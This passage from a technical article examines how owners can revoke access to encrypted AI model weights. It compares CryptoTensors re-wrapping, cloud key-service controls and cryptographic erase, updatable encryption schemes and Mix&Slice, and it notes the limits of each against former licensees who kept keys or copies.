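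### Revoking one hospital's access

Suppose a company licenses a fully encrypted model to three hospitals, and one contract ends. With LUKS, the company could delete that hospital's key slot. A CryptoTensors file has no key slot for each hospital, because its header holds one wrapped key per tensor and all three hospitals use the same M. The company has to make the broker refuse that hospital's requests instead. If the company handed out M as a file and has no broker, it has to replace M and give the new key only to the other two hospitals.

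Replacing M means re-wrapping. The company generates a new master key M' and computes, for each of the 707 tensors,

R'ⱼ = Enc(M', Dec(M, Rⱼ)).

It then signs the new header. The CryptoTensors library has a function for this, which can also replace the release policy. The function leaves the data keys, the encrypted tensors and their tags unchanged. The alternative is to re-encrypt every tensor under a new data key.

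| | Re-wrapping | Re-encryption |
|---|---|---|
| New keys | 1 master key | 1 master key and 707 data keys |
| Wrapped keys replaced | 707, about 59 KB of header text | 707, about 59 KB of header text |
| Signatures | 1 | 1 |
| Weights | untouched | 65 GB read and 65 GB written |

Re-encrypting a 32B model on the test server would take about four minutes, judging by the PyTorch times for loading and saving an encrypted model of that size. Re-wrapping involves only 707 very short encryptions and should take well under a second.

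The new header is usually about as long as the old one, and the format allows spaces at the end of a header, so software can often overwrite the header without moving the weights. The two remaining hospitals then need only M' and the new header, if their tools can replace the header separately. If the weights were re-encrypted instead, the hospitals would have to download all 65 GB again.

The company could also give each hospital its own header and master key from the start, while using the same encrypted tensors in every file. It could then withdraw one hospital's master key without affecting the other hospitals. But all three headers would contain the same 707 data keys, so a hospital that had saved those keys could decrypt the tensors in any of the three files.

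### What the hospital can still open

As with LUKS, an old header still works with an old key, so a hospital that kept M and the file it downloaded can keep decrypting the model.

A hospital that deleted the file may be able to get it back. Zhu and colleagues say that owners can safely distribute encrypted files through public model hubs, which is true as long as outsiders have no key. But if the hub keeps earlier versions, a hospital that saved only the 32 bytes of M can download the old file later and decrypt it. Removing the earlier versions does not help if the hospital saved the data keys, because they also open the tensors in the re-wrapped file. All 707 keys take up less than 23 KB. Only re-encrypting the tensors would stop these keys from opening the file now on the hub.

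The broker sends M itself to the loader, so it cannot prevent a hospital from saving these keys. The library wipes its data keys from memory after use, but modified software could save them first. If the broker later refuses a request, it stops only a hospital that has to ask again.

A running server does not need to request the key again, because it holds the plaintext weights in memory. It can keep answering prompts until someone restarts it, perhaps months later. A user can also load the model and call the library's normal save function without encryption settings, which writes an ordinary, unencrypted Safetensors file. At the speeds in the paper, this would take less than three minutes for the 32B model. Releasing keys only to attested hardware is meant to prevent this kind of copying.

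### The broker's part in revocation

The release policy is embedded in the header, so the departing hospital can avoid a rule in the new header that excludes it by sending the broker the old header, which still has a valid signature and more permissive rules. A broker that follows only the paper's procedure will accept that header and return M. The company therefore has to make the broker stop releasing M or give it a separate list of excluded customers. Once the broker stops releasing M, the other hospitals cannot reload their old files either, so the company should send them the new header first.

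Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy, and they treat protecting it and distributing keys as out of scope. They also leave the details of how the format would work with a remote broker to future work. The attacker in their threat model has the whole file but none of its keys. CryptoTensors protects strongly against this attacker, who would have to guess a random 256-bit key rather than a passphrase, but the departing hospital has already had the keys.

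## Cloud key services: disabling a key that protects stored weights

The CryptoTensors broker gives the customer its wrapping key, and a customer who saves that key no longer needs the broker. Cloud key services keep the wrapping key in their own tamper-resistant hardware and never release it. To open a file, a customer sends the wrapped data key to the service, which unwraps it and returns the data key. The owner can stop the service from unwrapping data keys at any time, but, as with the broker, this affects only parties who still need it to unwrap one.

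Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, calls its key service Key Management Service (KMS) and a wrapping key a "KMS key". Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer similar services.

### How KMS supplies a data key

Suppose a company stores a 64 GB weights file in S3, AWS's storage service, where each stored file is called an "object". KMS accepts at most 4 KB in an encryption request, so it cannot encrypt the weights directly. Instead, it supplies a data key in five steps.

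1. A program asks KMS for a new data key and names the wrapping key to use.
2. KMS checks that the program has permission and that the wrapping key is enabled.
3. KMS generates a data key K and wraps it under the wrapping key, k, inside its hardware.
4. KMS returns K in plaintext together with the wrapped key, Enc(k, K). It keeps k but no copy of K.
5. The program encrypts the weights with K, stores the wrapped key beside them and erases K from memory.

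To read the file later, a program sends the wrapped key back to KMS, which repeats the checks and returns K.

Whether a reader can save the data key, K, depends on whose software decrypts the file. With server-side encryption, S3 requests K, decrypts the file and sends the reader plaintext weights, so the reader never sees K or the encrypted file. With client-side encryption, the reader's own software requests K and decrypts the file, so the reader could save K. A reader who did so can still download and decrypt the file after the company withdraws their permission to use KMS, unless it also withdraws their separate permission to read from S3.

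### Five actions that owners confuse

"Revoking the key" could mean any of the actions below. The middle column covers only objects in the store and readers who have to go through KMS.

| Action | Who can still read old objects | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one party's permission | Everyone else with permission | Yes |
| Rotate the wrapping key | Everyone who could before | No need |
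| Disable the wrapping key | Nobody | Yes, by enabling it |
| Schedule the wrapping key's deletion | Nobody | Yes, until the waiting period ends |
| Re-encrypt under a new data key and a new wrapping key | Parties with permission to use the new wrapping key | Only if the old objects and keys still exist |

Removing a permission is the usual way to shut out one customer or employee. An owner who edits only the key's main policy may leave some access in place, because KMS also allows access through grants, which are permissions separate from that policy. For example, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, attaching an encrypted disk to a virtual machine creates a grant that allows the machine's host to decrypt the disk's data key.

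Rotating a key does not revoke anyone's access. When an owner turns on automatic rotation, KMS generates new material for the wrapping key every year. It keeps the old material so that it can still unwrap older data keys, and the same people have permission to use both. AWS warns that rotation does not replace data keys or re-encrypt any data, and that it "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key." Academic critics of rotation by re-wrapping raise the same problem.

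An owner can also rotate manually by creating a second wrapping key and pointing the company's software to it. Old objects still depend on the first key, so disabling it too early makes them unreadable. In Google Cloud, each rotation creates a new key version, and disabling one version blocks only the data keys wrapped under it.

Disabling a wrapping key immediately stops everyone, including the owner, from using it, and so does scheduling its deletion. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the owner chooses a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the key still exists. Anyone with the right permissions can cancel the deletion and then enable the key again. Until the waiting period ends, scheduling deletion gives no more protection than disabling the key.

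Of the five, only re-encryption makes a saved data key useless against the stored object. S3, like a model hub, can keep earlier versions of an object, so the owner has to delete those too.

In January 2026 AWS added an operation that re-wraps an object's data key, which is easy to mistake for re-encrypting the object. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) describes it as a way to change the encryption key of an object of any size without moving data. It is fast because, according to AWS's user guide, S3 encrypts only the object's existing data key again and leaves the object itself unchanged. An owner can use it to move an object from one customer-managed wrapping key to another, and can run it on a whole bucket (S3's term for a collection of objects).

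With server-side encryption, this operation is almost as good as re-encrypting. The old data key stays in use, but readers never received it, so no former reader can have saved it. The owner could move the weights to a new wrapping key and give only the remaining customers permission to use it. The former customer would still have permission to use the old wrapping key, but that key would no longer unlock the weights. With client-side encryption, a saved data key still works after the operation, because S3 changes only its own layer of encryption and not the customer's layer underneath.

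Changing the wrapping key takes more work for a virtual disk. AWS's guidance involves creating a new volume, attaching it to a new virtual machine, putting that machine into service and deleting the old machine. An owner can also copy a snapshot (a saved image of a disk) and choose a different wrapping key for the copy.

### Disabling the key while a server is running

Suppose an inference server reads its weights from an encrypted AWS EBS virtual disk. EBS stores a copy of the disk's data key with the disk, encrypted under a wrapping key in KMS, AWS's key management service. On another machine, a program processes client-side encrypted files whose data keys are encrypted under the same wrapping key. It keeps each data key in memory for ten minutes to avoid calling KMS for every file. The operator then disables the wrapping key.

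| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The server starts and its disk attaches | KMS unwraps the disk's data key, the host's hardware keeps it, and the server loads the weights |
| 09:58 | The file program requests a data key | KMS returns the key, and the program caches it |
| 10:00 | The operator disables the wrapping key | The server keeps answering prompts |
| Usually seconds later | The change reaches all of KMS | KMS refuses new requests |
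| 10:08 | The cached data key expires | The file program can no longer decrypt |
| Tuesday | The inference program crashes and restarts | It reads the weights from the attached disk and carries on |
| Friday | Someone stops the machine and starts it again | The disk cannot attach, and the server stays down |

The operator disabled the key on Monday, but the server kept running until someone happened to restart the machine on Friday. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* confirms this order of events for the disk. Disabling the wrapping key has no immediate effect on the machine or its disk, because the host encrypts and decrypts with the data key. The host's Nitro hardware, a set of AWS-designed cards that handle disk traffic, holds the data key until someone detaches the disk. After that, any attempt to attach the disk fails until the wrapping key is usable again.

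In a June 2026 post on its security blog, AWS noted that a disk can run this way for months or years without a request to KMS. A server with steady traffic and a reliable operator might therefore keep running after the end of the contract that the owner was trying to terminate.

The delay within KMS itself is much shorter. A change of settings usually takes a few seconds to reach all of the machines KMS runs on, but sometimes takes several minutes. During that time, one request may fail and the next succeed. A former holder who knows the cut-off is coming could request one last data key during the delay, but could more easily have done so the day before.

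If an application caches data keys, disabling the wrapping key takes effect after a delay that the application's developer chooses. AWS's encryption library requires developers to set a maximum age for each cached key. With a ten-minute limit, a program that obeys the limit stops within ten minutes of its last successful request. A one-day limit saves more calls to KMS but lets the program run for up to a day. A customer who controls the software can ignore the limit. S3 has its own caching feature, which keeps an intermediate key for a limited time to reduce calls to KMS, so disabling the wrapping key may not make every read fail immediately when this feature is on.

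An operator who wants the server to stop on Monday also has to stop the machine. It is safer to disable the key first, because software that automatically replaces failed servers might otherwise start another one while the key still works.

This is possible only if the operator controls the machine. If a customer runs the model in their own AWS account under the company's wrapping key, the company can disable the key but cannot detach the disk. The customer can keep the server running and copy the weights to a disk encrypted under their own wrapping key. Disabling the company's key does not affect that copy, which the customer could also have made long before the contract ended. AWS advises customers who receive a shared encrypted snapshot to copy it under their own key, in case the owner withdraws the original.

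On Azure, by contrast, reads and writes on managed disks generally start to fail about an hour after a customer disables the wrapping key, and Azure shuts down the virtual machines that use those disks. Google Cloud lets customers choose whether a virtual machine stops when they revoke its disk's key, and by default it keeps running. Services built on a cloud provider may have their own rules. Camunda's *Key state behavior*, which covers a hosted service for automating business processes, warns that disabling a customer's AWS key makes the customer's cluster inaccessible and may freeze it.

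An automatic shutdown would move the cut-off in the example from Friday to late Monday morning. It would also cause an outage within about an hour if an operator disabled the key by mistake, whereas on AWS the operator might notice and re-enable it before anything stopped.

### A safeguard that gets in the way

AWS's June 2026 post was mainly about preventing accidental deletion. It introduced a tool that reports when someone last used a wrapping key, and a policy condition based on the same information. The sample policy stops everyone from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion if anyone has used it in the past 365 days.

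This policy could delay an owner's response to a theft. The key that urgently needs disabling is probably in daily use, so the operator would have to edit the policy before disabling the key. Someone should test that edit in advance and make sure that the person on call has permission to make it. Removing the permission the thief is using would still work, if the owner knew whose it was.

The same policy may fail to protect a key that a server still needs. If a disk has been attached for 13 months and nothing else uses its wrapping key, the key's last recorded use is more than 365 days old, so the policy allows deletion. AWS warns about such disks and recommends checking for volumes and snapshots that depend on a key before deleting it, however long ago the last request was.

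### Cryptographic erase: revoking everyone's access

Once the waiting period ends, KMS permanently deletes the wrapping key. If every usable copy of the data key was wrapped under it, the deletion is a cryptographic erase, after which no one, including the owner and AWS, can decrypt the stored weights.

The main US guidance is NIST Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, whose second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In the July draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set out detailed conditions for cryptographic erase. They noted that it may be the only practical way to wipe cloud storage, since customers, such as an owner of weights in S3, cannot get at the physical drives to shred them.

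The draft recommends considering cryptographic erase when all the data was encrypted before storage, the owner knows where the keys are and can wipe those places, and the owner wipes every copy of the keys that encrypted the data. If wrapping keys protect the data keys, the owner must be able to wipe the wrapping keys. The draft advises against relying on the method if sensitive data was, or may have been, on the storage before encryption began. A company that once saved an unencrypted training checkpoint next to its encrypted weights would have to delete the checkpoint some other way.

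The hardest condition to check is that no key survives in a backup or in escrow (a copy left with a third party for emergencies). Chandramouli and Hibbard say that if keys have been backed up or escrowed, organisations should not trust cryptographic erase unless they have high confidence in where and how the outside copies were kept. NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) lists a clarification of when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable" among the changes since 2014. According to BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, the final text still warns that the method may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up, escrowed or externally stored the keys.

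For weights under a KMS key, the owner would have to account for several kinds of copy:

- A customer's software may have saved the data key.
- A running server may hold the data key in its disk hardware, and its attached disk stays readable even after KMS deletes the wrapping key.
- Someone may have copied a snapshot or object under a different wrapping key.
- If the owner used the new S3 operation to re-wrap an object's data key, an earlier wrapped copy once existed under the previous wrapping key. The owner has to rely on AWS to have removed it, or destroy the previous wrapping key too.

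The owner also has to trust AWS to destroy the wrapping key, since no customer can inspect the hardware. In January 2026, the engineering body IEEE was still developing a recommended practice for wiping cloud and virtual storage, according to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation by the storage industry association SNIA. That document may offer more specific advice once it is finished.

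Cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard, but it takes at least seven days with an ordinary KMS key. An owner who needs to act faster can generate the wrapping key's material outside AWS and import it. Deleting the imported material makes the key unusable with no waiting period. AWS describes this deletion as reversible because the owner can import the same material again, so it counts as cryptographic erase only if the owner also destroys the outside copy.

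### Losing the owner's own access

The outside copy of the key material does not help if the owner deletes the KMS key itself, rather than just its imported material. The data is then lost because, according to AWS, nobody can create a new symmetric KMS key that decrypts the old key's ciphertexts. A cautious owner who wants the data erased should still destroy the outside copy. The restriction comes from how KMS works, so someone who has the material and the ciphertext, and can work out the format, may be able to decrypt the data without KMS.

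The waiting period is meant to catch mistakes. AWS suggests setting an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use a key awaiting deletion. But a server whose disk is already attached makes no requests to KMS, so the alarm can stay silent for all 30 days even though the server depends on the key. KMS then deletes the key, and the server fails at its next restart with no way to recover the disk. If someone notices before that restart, they can still copy the weights off the attached disk, since the host still has the data key.

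An attacker with enough permissions could schedule the key's deletion. The company's servers would immediately be unable to restart or fetch weights from S3, and the weights would be unrecoverable after 7 to 30 days unless someone cancelled the deletion. Few people should therefore have permission to delete the key, and the owner should keep another copy of the weights under a separate wrapping key, preferably in an account that the same administrators do not control.

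With that second copy, the owner can delete the first wrapping key to revoke everyone's access and still let some customers use the model. The owner encrypts the second copy under a new data key, gives the remaining customers access to it, confirms that they can load the model, and then deletes the first wrapping key.

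## Re-encryption made cheaper: updatable encryption and Mix&Slice

Re-wrapping leaves the data key unchanged, so only re-encryption shuts out someone who saved that key and can still reach the store. A fast computer can re-encrypt 64 GB in minutes, but if the file is on someone else's server, the owner also has to download it and upload it again, which takes about 85 minutes each way at 100 megabits per second. The owner could avoid the transfer by giving the server the old and new keys, but then the server could read the weights.

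Updatable encryption lets a server change the key on stored data without seeing the plaintext. Mix&Slice scrambles a file so thoroughly that the owner only has to re-encrypt a small part of it. Lazy revocation delays re-encryption until someone next writes to the data. All three take less work than ordinary re-encryption, but none can revoke access from a former holder who kept enough of the file.

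### Why re-wrapping fails against a saved data key

In *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (2017), Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues analysed re-wrapping as Amazon and Google used it. Companies relied on it to meet rules such as the payment card industry's requirement to rotate keys, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had worked out what protection it gave.

They described the attacker's task as a game. The system has several wrapping keys, and the attacker has stolen some of them. The attacker submits two messages, the system encrypts one of them under a key the attacker does not have, and the attacker has to say which one it was. The attacker may also ask the system to move data from one key to another. If the request would move the target ciphertext to a stolen key, the system returns only the new header, because the attacker could decrypt the full ciphertext.

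An attacker with even one stolen wrapping key always wins this game against re-wrapping. The attacker asks the system to move the target to the stolen key and gets back only a header, but that header contains the data key wrapped under the stolen key. The attacker can unwrap the data key and use it to decrypt the ciphertext received at the start. The real-world counterpart is an intruder on the owner's machine who takes part in a rotation and sees the headers the server sends.

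Everspaugh and colleagues fixed this with a small change that barely affects speed, in a scheme they call KSS. It splits the data key into two random-looking shares, storing one in the header and the other beside the encrypted data. Either share alone reveals nothing, and each rotation replaces both.

KSS still keeps the same data key for the life of the file, which leaves it open to what the paper calls an exfiltration attack. An intruder who briefly controls both the key server and the storage can work out the data key of every stored object and copy the keys out. If the owner then discovers the break-in and re-wraps everything under new wrapping keys, the intruder's copied data keys still open all of those objects.

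One objection is that the intruder could have read all the plaintext during the break-in, so the later access adds nothing. Everspaugh and colleagues reply that the intruder needs to take only one short key per object, not the object itself. For a 64 GB weights file, that is 32 bytes instead of 64 billion. A contractor who would set off alarms by copying a 2 TB model could write its data key on a sheet of paper, as 64 letters and digits, and wait for a chance to get the encrypted file. The objection is much stronger when the former holder is a customer who ran the model on its own servers, because that customer had the whole file and could copy it without setting off an alarm.

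The paper therefore sets a stricter requirement that an old ciphertext and its old key must not help an attacker break the re-encrypted version. Re-wrapping and KSS both fail this requirement because the data key never changes. Garrison and colleagues had found a similar problem the year before in schemes where a server converts ciphertexts for new recipients. They concluded that, under realistic assumptions, these schemes do not work with hybrid encryption, the usual arrangement in which a slow method protects only a short data key.

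### Changing a key without decrypting

In updatable encryption, the owner computes a short token from the old and new keys and sends it to the server. The server uses the token to convert the stored ciphertext into one under the new key. The token should reveal nothing to the server about the plaintext or the keys, and its length does not depend on the size of the file.

A toy example with small numbers shows how this can work. Let m be one number in the file, k the key, and h a public number that depends on the position in the file. The ciphertext is

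c = m + kh (mod 101),

where "mod 101" means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. With m = 5, k = 20 and h = 7, the sum is 5 + 140 = 145, so c = 44.

The owner now wants to move to the key 33 and sends the server only the difference, 33 − 20 = 13. The server computes

c' = 44 + 13 × 7 = 135, which leaves 34.

Encrypting 5 directly under the new key gives the same result, since 5 + 33 × 7 = 236 also leaves a remainder of 34. The server has handled 44, 7, 13 and 34, but not the 5 or either key. A reader with the new key subtracts 33 × 7 from 34 and gets 5 back. Using the old key on the new ciphertext gives 96.

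The toy scheme is not secure. It has only 101 possible keys, and anyone who knows a single number in the file can compute the key. Subtracting 5 from 44 leaves 39, and dividing by 7 (which, modulo 101, means multiplying by 29) gives 20. Parts of a weights file are easy to predict, so a real scheme has to keep the key secret even from someone who knows some of the numbers.

Real schemes replace kh with a function F(k, i) of the key and the position i. Its output has to look random to anyone without the key, and it has to satisfy

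F(k₁, i) + F(k₂, i) = F(k₁ + k₂, i).

Cryptographers call this a key-homomorphic pseudorandom function. The equation lets the server turn a ciphertext under key 20 into one under key 33 by adding F(13, i). ReCrypt, the full scheme in Everspaugh and colleagues' paper, uses nearly the same formula as the toy version, except that h is a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from the result. ReCrypt also keeps a disguised hash of the plaintext in the header so that a reader can detect tampering.

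One weakness of the toy example carries over to the real schemes. A former holder who kept the key 20 and learns the token 13 can add them to get the new key, 33. In ReCrypt, too, the token contains the difference between the old and new data keys, so a former holder with the old data key can compute the new one if a server log exposes the token or an administrator shares it. The server also has to delete the old ciphertext, because the old key still decrypts it.

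### How long 64 GB takes

Everspaugh and colleagues needed 2.4 hours to re-encrypt 1 GB with ReCrypt on one core of a 3.8 GHz processor, so 64 GB would take more than six days. The server can process blocks in parallel, so 64 cores would cut this to about 2.4 hours. But decryption takes just as long, and customers would have to do it each time they loaded the model. The paper recommends ReCrypt for data that is short or very valuable, and ideally both, such as payment card details. Model weights are valuable but very large.

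*Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) presents two faster designs. One replaces the elliptic curve with polynomial arithmetic and adds a small error to each result, which makes the key hard to recover. The errors build up with every rotation, so the scheme reserves space for them. In the version with the best overall speed, each 60-bit block holds 44 bits of data and 16 bits of padding, which turns 64 GB of weights into about 87 GB.

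The other design uses ordinary encryption and adds a new layer around the old ciphertext at each rotation. The server receives the key to the new layer in the token but cannot decrypt the layers underneath. A reader with the owner's current key can recover the keys to all the layers and has to decrypt the layers one by one. The owner fixes the maximum number of rotations when first encrypting the file.

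Boneh and colleagues timed their two designs and ReCrypt on a single core of the same machine. The speeds below are for 100 KB messages, and the times for 64 GB assume those speeds hold for the whole file.

| Scheme | Re-encryption speed | 64 GB, re-encryption | 64 GB, first encryption | Growth of a 32 KB message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCrypt | 0.14 MB/s | 5.3 days | 6.2 days | 3% |
| Polynomials with errors | 79.6 MB/s | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 36% |
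| Layers, up to 128 rotations | 3,766 MB/s | 17 seconds | 21 seconds | 19% |

The 17 seconds covers computation only. A hard disk that handles 250 MB per second would need more than eight minutes to read and write the file, so with layers the disk would be the bottleneck. The 19% growth is also misleading for weights, because the layered scheme reserves 48 bytes per permitted rotation for each message, regardless of its length. If the owner encrypts each of a model's 707 tensors as one message, 128 rotations take up about 4 MB in total.

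After about 50 rotations, removing the layers takes longer than decrypting with the polynomial scheme. Boneh and colleagues recommend layers for data that an owner will re-encrypt ten or twenty times, which seems about right for a model that a few dozen customers license before a better one replaces it. The polynomial scheme also lets an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts for decryption estimate how many times the owner has rotated the key. This would reveal people's ages in a national database that creates a record at each birth and rotates keys once a year, but few owners of model weights would mind.

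Boyd, Davies and colleagues (2019) proposed another family of schemes, SHINE, in which the owner can compute a token without fetching a header for each file. Updating a short message takes one exponentiation, the same kind of operation that makes ReCrypt slow. Updating 64 GB on one core would therefore probably still take days.

Compared with ordinary re-encryption, these schemes save data transfer but not computation. The machine that Boneh and colleagues used could run plain AES at 4.45 GB per second, or 64 GB in about 14 seconds. For 707 tensors under the layered scheme, the owner downloads about 82 KB of headers and uploads tokens of similar total size, instead of moving 64 GB each way. An owner who still has the plaintext weights can skip the download and upload a freshly encrypted file in 85 minutes. With twenty hosting sites, though, the uploads would take 28 hours, which makes tokens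 more attractive.

### Mix&Slice: making every fragment necessary

Updatable encryption needs a server that will run special software over the entire file. *Mix&Slice* (Bacis, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, 2016) is designed for servers that only store files. It encrypts the data so that a reader needs every part of the ciphertext to recover any of the plaintext. The owner can then revoke access by re-encrypting just one part.

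For example, a 64 GiB file of weights can be split into 1,024 fragments. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB.) The owner's software does the following.

1. It cuts the file into macro-blocks of 4 KiB, which gives about 16.8 million of them. Each macro-block consists of 1,024 mini-blocks of four bytes.
2. It encrypts the mini-blocks in groups of four with AES, which works on 16 bytes at a time. Each mini-block in the result now depends on all four in its group.
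3. It regroups the mini-blocks so that each new group has one member from each of four old groups, and encrypts again. Each mini-block now depends on 16 others, counting itself. Three more rounds raise this to 64, 256 and finally all 1,024.
4. It puts the first mini-block of every macro-block into fragment 1, the second of every macro-block into fragment 2, and so on. Each fragment is 64 MiB.

A reader who lacks one fragment lacks four bytes of every macro-block. Because of the mixing, those four bytes affect everything else in the macro-block, so the reader cannot decrypt any of it without guessing them.

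To revoke someone's access, the owner picks a fragment at random, downloads it, encrypts it again under a new key and uploads it over the old version. At 100 megabits per second this takes about 11 seconds, whereas downloading and re-uploading the whole file would take about three hours. The remaining users have to undo this extra encryption before they reverse the mixing. After several revocations, different fragments may be under different keys, but users need only the latest key because they can compute all the earlier ones from it. Only the owner can compute the next key.

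Rivest's all-or-nothing transform, proposed in the 1990s, also makes a file unreadable when part of it is missing. It encrypts the file under a random key and hides that key so that only someone with the complete ciphertext can recover it. This does not work for revocation, because anyone who has opened the file once can save the key and later read nearly all of the file without the missing part. Mix&Slice avoids this by making the output of every round as large as its input, so there is no short value that a former holder can save in place of the missing fragment.

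Bacis and colleagues measured decryption at 2.5 GB per second on a four-core desktop with hardware support for AES. At that rate, decrypting 64 GiB takes less than half a minute. Even their slowest setup, with one thread, no hardware support and nine rounds of encryption instead of five, decrypted data faster than a 100-megabit connection could deliver it.

They also tested the scheme on Swift, an open-source cloud storage system, with files of up to 1 GB. One test used 1,000 files, with 50 reads after every revocation. For medium-sized and large files, throughput was orders of magnitude higher with fragments than when they rewrote the whole file at each revocation. For small files, the many requests needed to fetch the fragments outweighed the benefit. A 64 GiB model is well beyond what they tested, but the owner could store it as 64 objects of 1 GiB each and re-encrypt 1 MiB of each object.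 Readers would also not have to hold all 64 GiB in memory, since on ordinary cloud storage they need every fragment of an object before they can start decrypting it.

Four bytes may not be enough protection for valuable weights. A former holder who has the old key and 1,023 readable fragments faces 2³² guesses for each macro-block, or about 2⁵⁶ for the whole file. DES, an old US encryption standard, has the same number of possible keys, and a purpose-built machine searched them all within days in the late 1990s. Bacis and colleagues also tested eight-byte mini-blocks, which raise the number of guesses to 2⁶⁴ per macro-block but need nearly twice as many rounds. Re-encrypting two fragments at each revocation instead of one also raises it to 2⁶⁴ and takes another 11 seconds.

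### Copies that defeat Mix&Slice

Suppose a customer downloaded all 1,024 fragments during its contract and kept the key. After the contract ends, the owner re-encrypts fragment 700 on the server. The customer still has the original fragment 700, so it reverses the mixing on its own copy and gets the weights. Re-encrypting all 1,024 fragments would not stop this customer either.

A customer that kept only some fragments can still open the file only if it kept every fragment the owner has since re-encrypted. If it kept a share s of the fragments and the owner has re-encrypted n different ones, the chance of this is sⁿ.

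| Share kept | After 1 revocation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (32 GiB) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% (58 GiB) | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Bacis and colleagues write that the chance falls to almost nothing after a few changes, even for someone who stored a large share of the fragments. But it falls rather slowly for someone who stored 90% of them, and a model with few customers may not ever have ten revocations. The owner can speed this up by re-encrypting ten fragments at each revocation, which requires moving only 640 MiB in each direction.

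A former holder does better by keeping half of every mini-block than by keeping half of the fragments. Whichever fragment the owner re-encrypts, the former holder already has two of the four bytes it changes in each macro-block and can find the other two in at most 65,536 guesses. An ordinary computer can do this for the whole file. A second revocation raises the number of guesses per macro-block back to 2³².

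The paper's answer to these attacks is that they require nearly as much storage as the plaintext, so the user might as well have saved the plaintext. But the owner of model weights is worried that the customer will do exactly that. The customer could also save less than the full 64 GB by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, which would keep a slightly worse model in a quarter of the space.

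*Mix&Slice for Efficient Access Revocation on Outsourced Data* (Rosa, Samarati and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, fairly presents the technique as a way to revoke access for users who know the encryption key. The encyclopedia entry *Mix&Slice* (Rosa, 2025) goes further, stating that after revocation the file becomes "unintelligible to those from whom access has been revoked". This is true of the file on the server if the former holder did not save enough of it beforehand.

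### Lazy revocation and frequent departures

Lazy revocation takes even less work, because each stored file keeps its old data key until someone next changes the file. Suppose a team stores a base model that never changes and an adapter (a small file of adjustments to that model) that it rewrites every Friday. Eva leaves on Monday with all her old keys. If she can still reach the store, she can read the current adapter until Friday, but not the one that replaces it. She can also read the base model for as long as nobody rewrites it.

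The usual defence of lazy revocation, which Everspaugh and colleagues had to answer, is that Eva could have copied the old files while she had access, so protecting them now gains little. This holds for short documents she opened every day, but is weaker for a 2 TB model that she was allowed to use and never downloaded. An owner can therefore re-encrypt large finished models straight away and use lazy revocation for everything else.

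Garrison and colleagues used lazy re-encryption in their simulations because they wanted a low estimate of how much work revocation takes. They modelled an organisation that stores files with a cloud provider it does not trust with their contents. Staff get access through roles, such as "accounts" or "engineering", and cryptography enforces who can read what. The paper describes two versions of the system, one with ordinary public-key encryption and one with identity-based encryption, in which a person's name or email address serves as the public key. The simulations applied a random stream of changes, such as people joining and leaving roles.

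Removing one member from a role can take hundreds or thousands of identity-based encryptions. Suppose a role has 40 members and opens 300 files, and two other roles can also open each file. When one member leaves, the role needs a new key, which the administrator encrypts for each of the 39 who remain. Each file also needs a new data key for future writes, encrypted once for each of the three roles, which adds 900 encryptions. The total is 939, and the stored files have not changed. According to Garrison and colleagues, public-key encryption is orders of magnitude slower than symmetric encryption, and most identity-based schemes are about ten times slower still.

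They concluded that the overhead was likely to be prohibitive even in organisations where access changes only occasionally. This should worry an AI company that wants to use cryptography to control which staff can open thousands of checkpoints and datasets. It is less relevant to licensing one model. If 300 customers share one file and one leaves, the company has to wrap one new data key 299 times, which takes a fraction of a second with symmetric wrapping keys.

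Frequent departures are a bigger problem for the weights themselves. If a 64 GB model is on 20 servers and one customer leaves each week, re-encrypting every copy after each departure means uploading about 67 TB a year. With Mix&Slice, the owner would upload about 70 GB a year and download the same amount. With updatable encryption, the owner would send only tokens, but the servers would still have to rewrite 67 TB a year on their own disks. The owner could also re-encrypt once a month and accept that some former customers will be able to open the stored copy for up to four weeks.

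Each scheme depends on the former holder not having certain copies. None of them helps if the former holder has the plaintext weights.

| Scheme | Still works if the former holder has | Fails if the former holder also has |
|---|---|---|
| Re-wrapping | An old wrapping key | The data key, or an old wrapped key that the wrapping key opens |
| KSS | An old wrapping key and the wrapped share of the data key | The data key, or the matching share stored beside the file |
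| Updatable encryption (ReCrypt, polynomials, layers) | The old data key | The old encrypted file, or the update token |
| Mix&Slice | The old key and a small part of the encrypted file | The original of every re-encrypted fragment, or enough of each to guess the rest |
| Lazy revocation, before the next write | An old wrapping key, if the owner has deleted the wrapped key | The data key |
| Lazy revocation, after the next write | The old data key and the old file | The new data key |

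The table's entries for re-wrapping, KSS, and lazy revocation before the next write apply if the former holder can still get the encrypted file, for example from a public download site. In the last row, only the new version is safe, because the former holder can still read the old one.

Updatable encryption and Mix&Slice also depend on the server to delete what the owner replaces. Garrison and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could restore earlier versions of files, but they exclude this from their threat model. They suggest that an owner could detect it by comparing the store with records kept elsewhere. That check would not catch a provider that leaves the current fragment in place and gives a former customer an old one.

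## AACS: revoking players after the discs are sold

Updatable encryption and Mix&Slice both need a server that replaces the stored file, but nobody can replace the file on a film disc once a customer has taken it home. Studios selling films on HD DVD and Blu-ray therefore needed a way to revoke players using only future discs. They used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), whose first revocations, in 2007, were a large public test of the idea.

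Eight companies, including Intel, Sony and Disney, published the AACS specification. A licensing body called AACS LA issues keys to the manufacturers of players, which can be standalone machines or PC programs such as WinDVD. Many players never go online, so each one has to rely on the keys its manufacturer installed and the data on the disc.

### From a player's keys to the film

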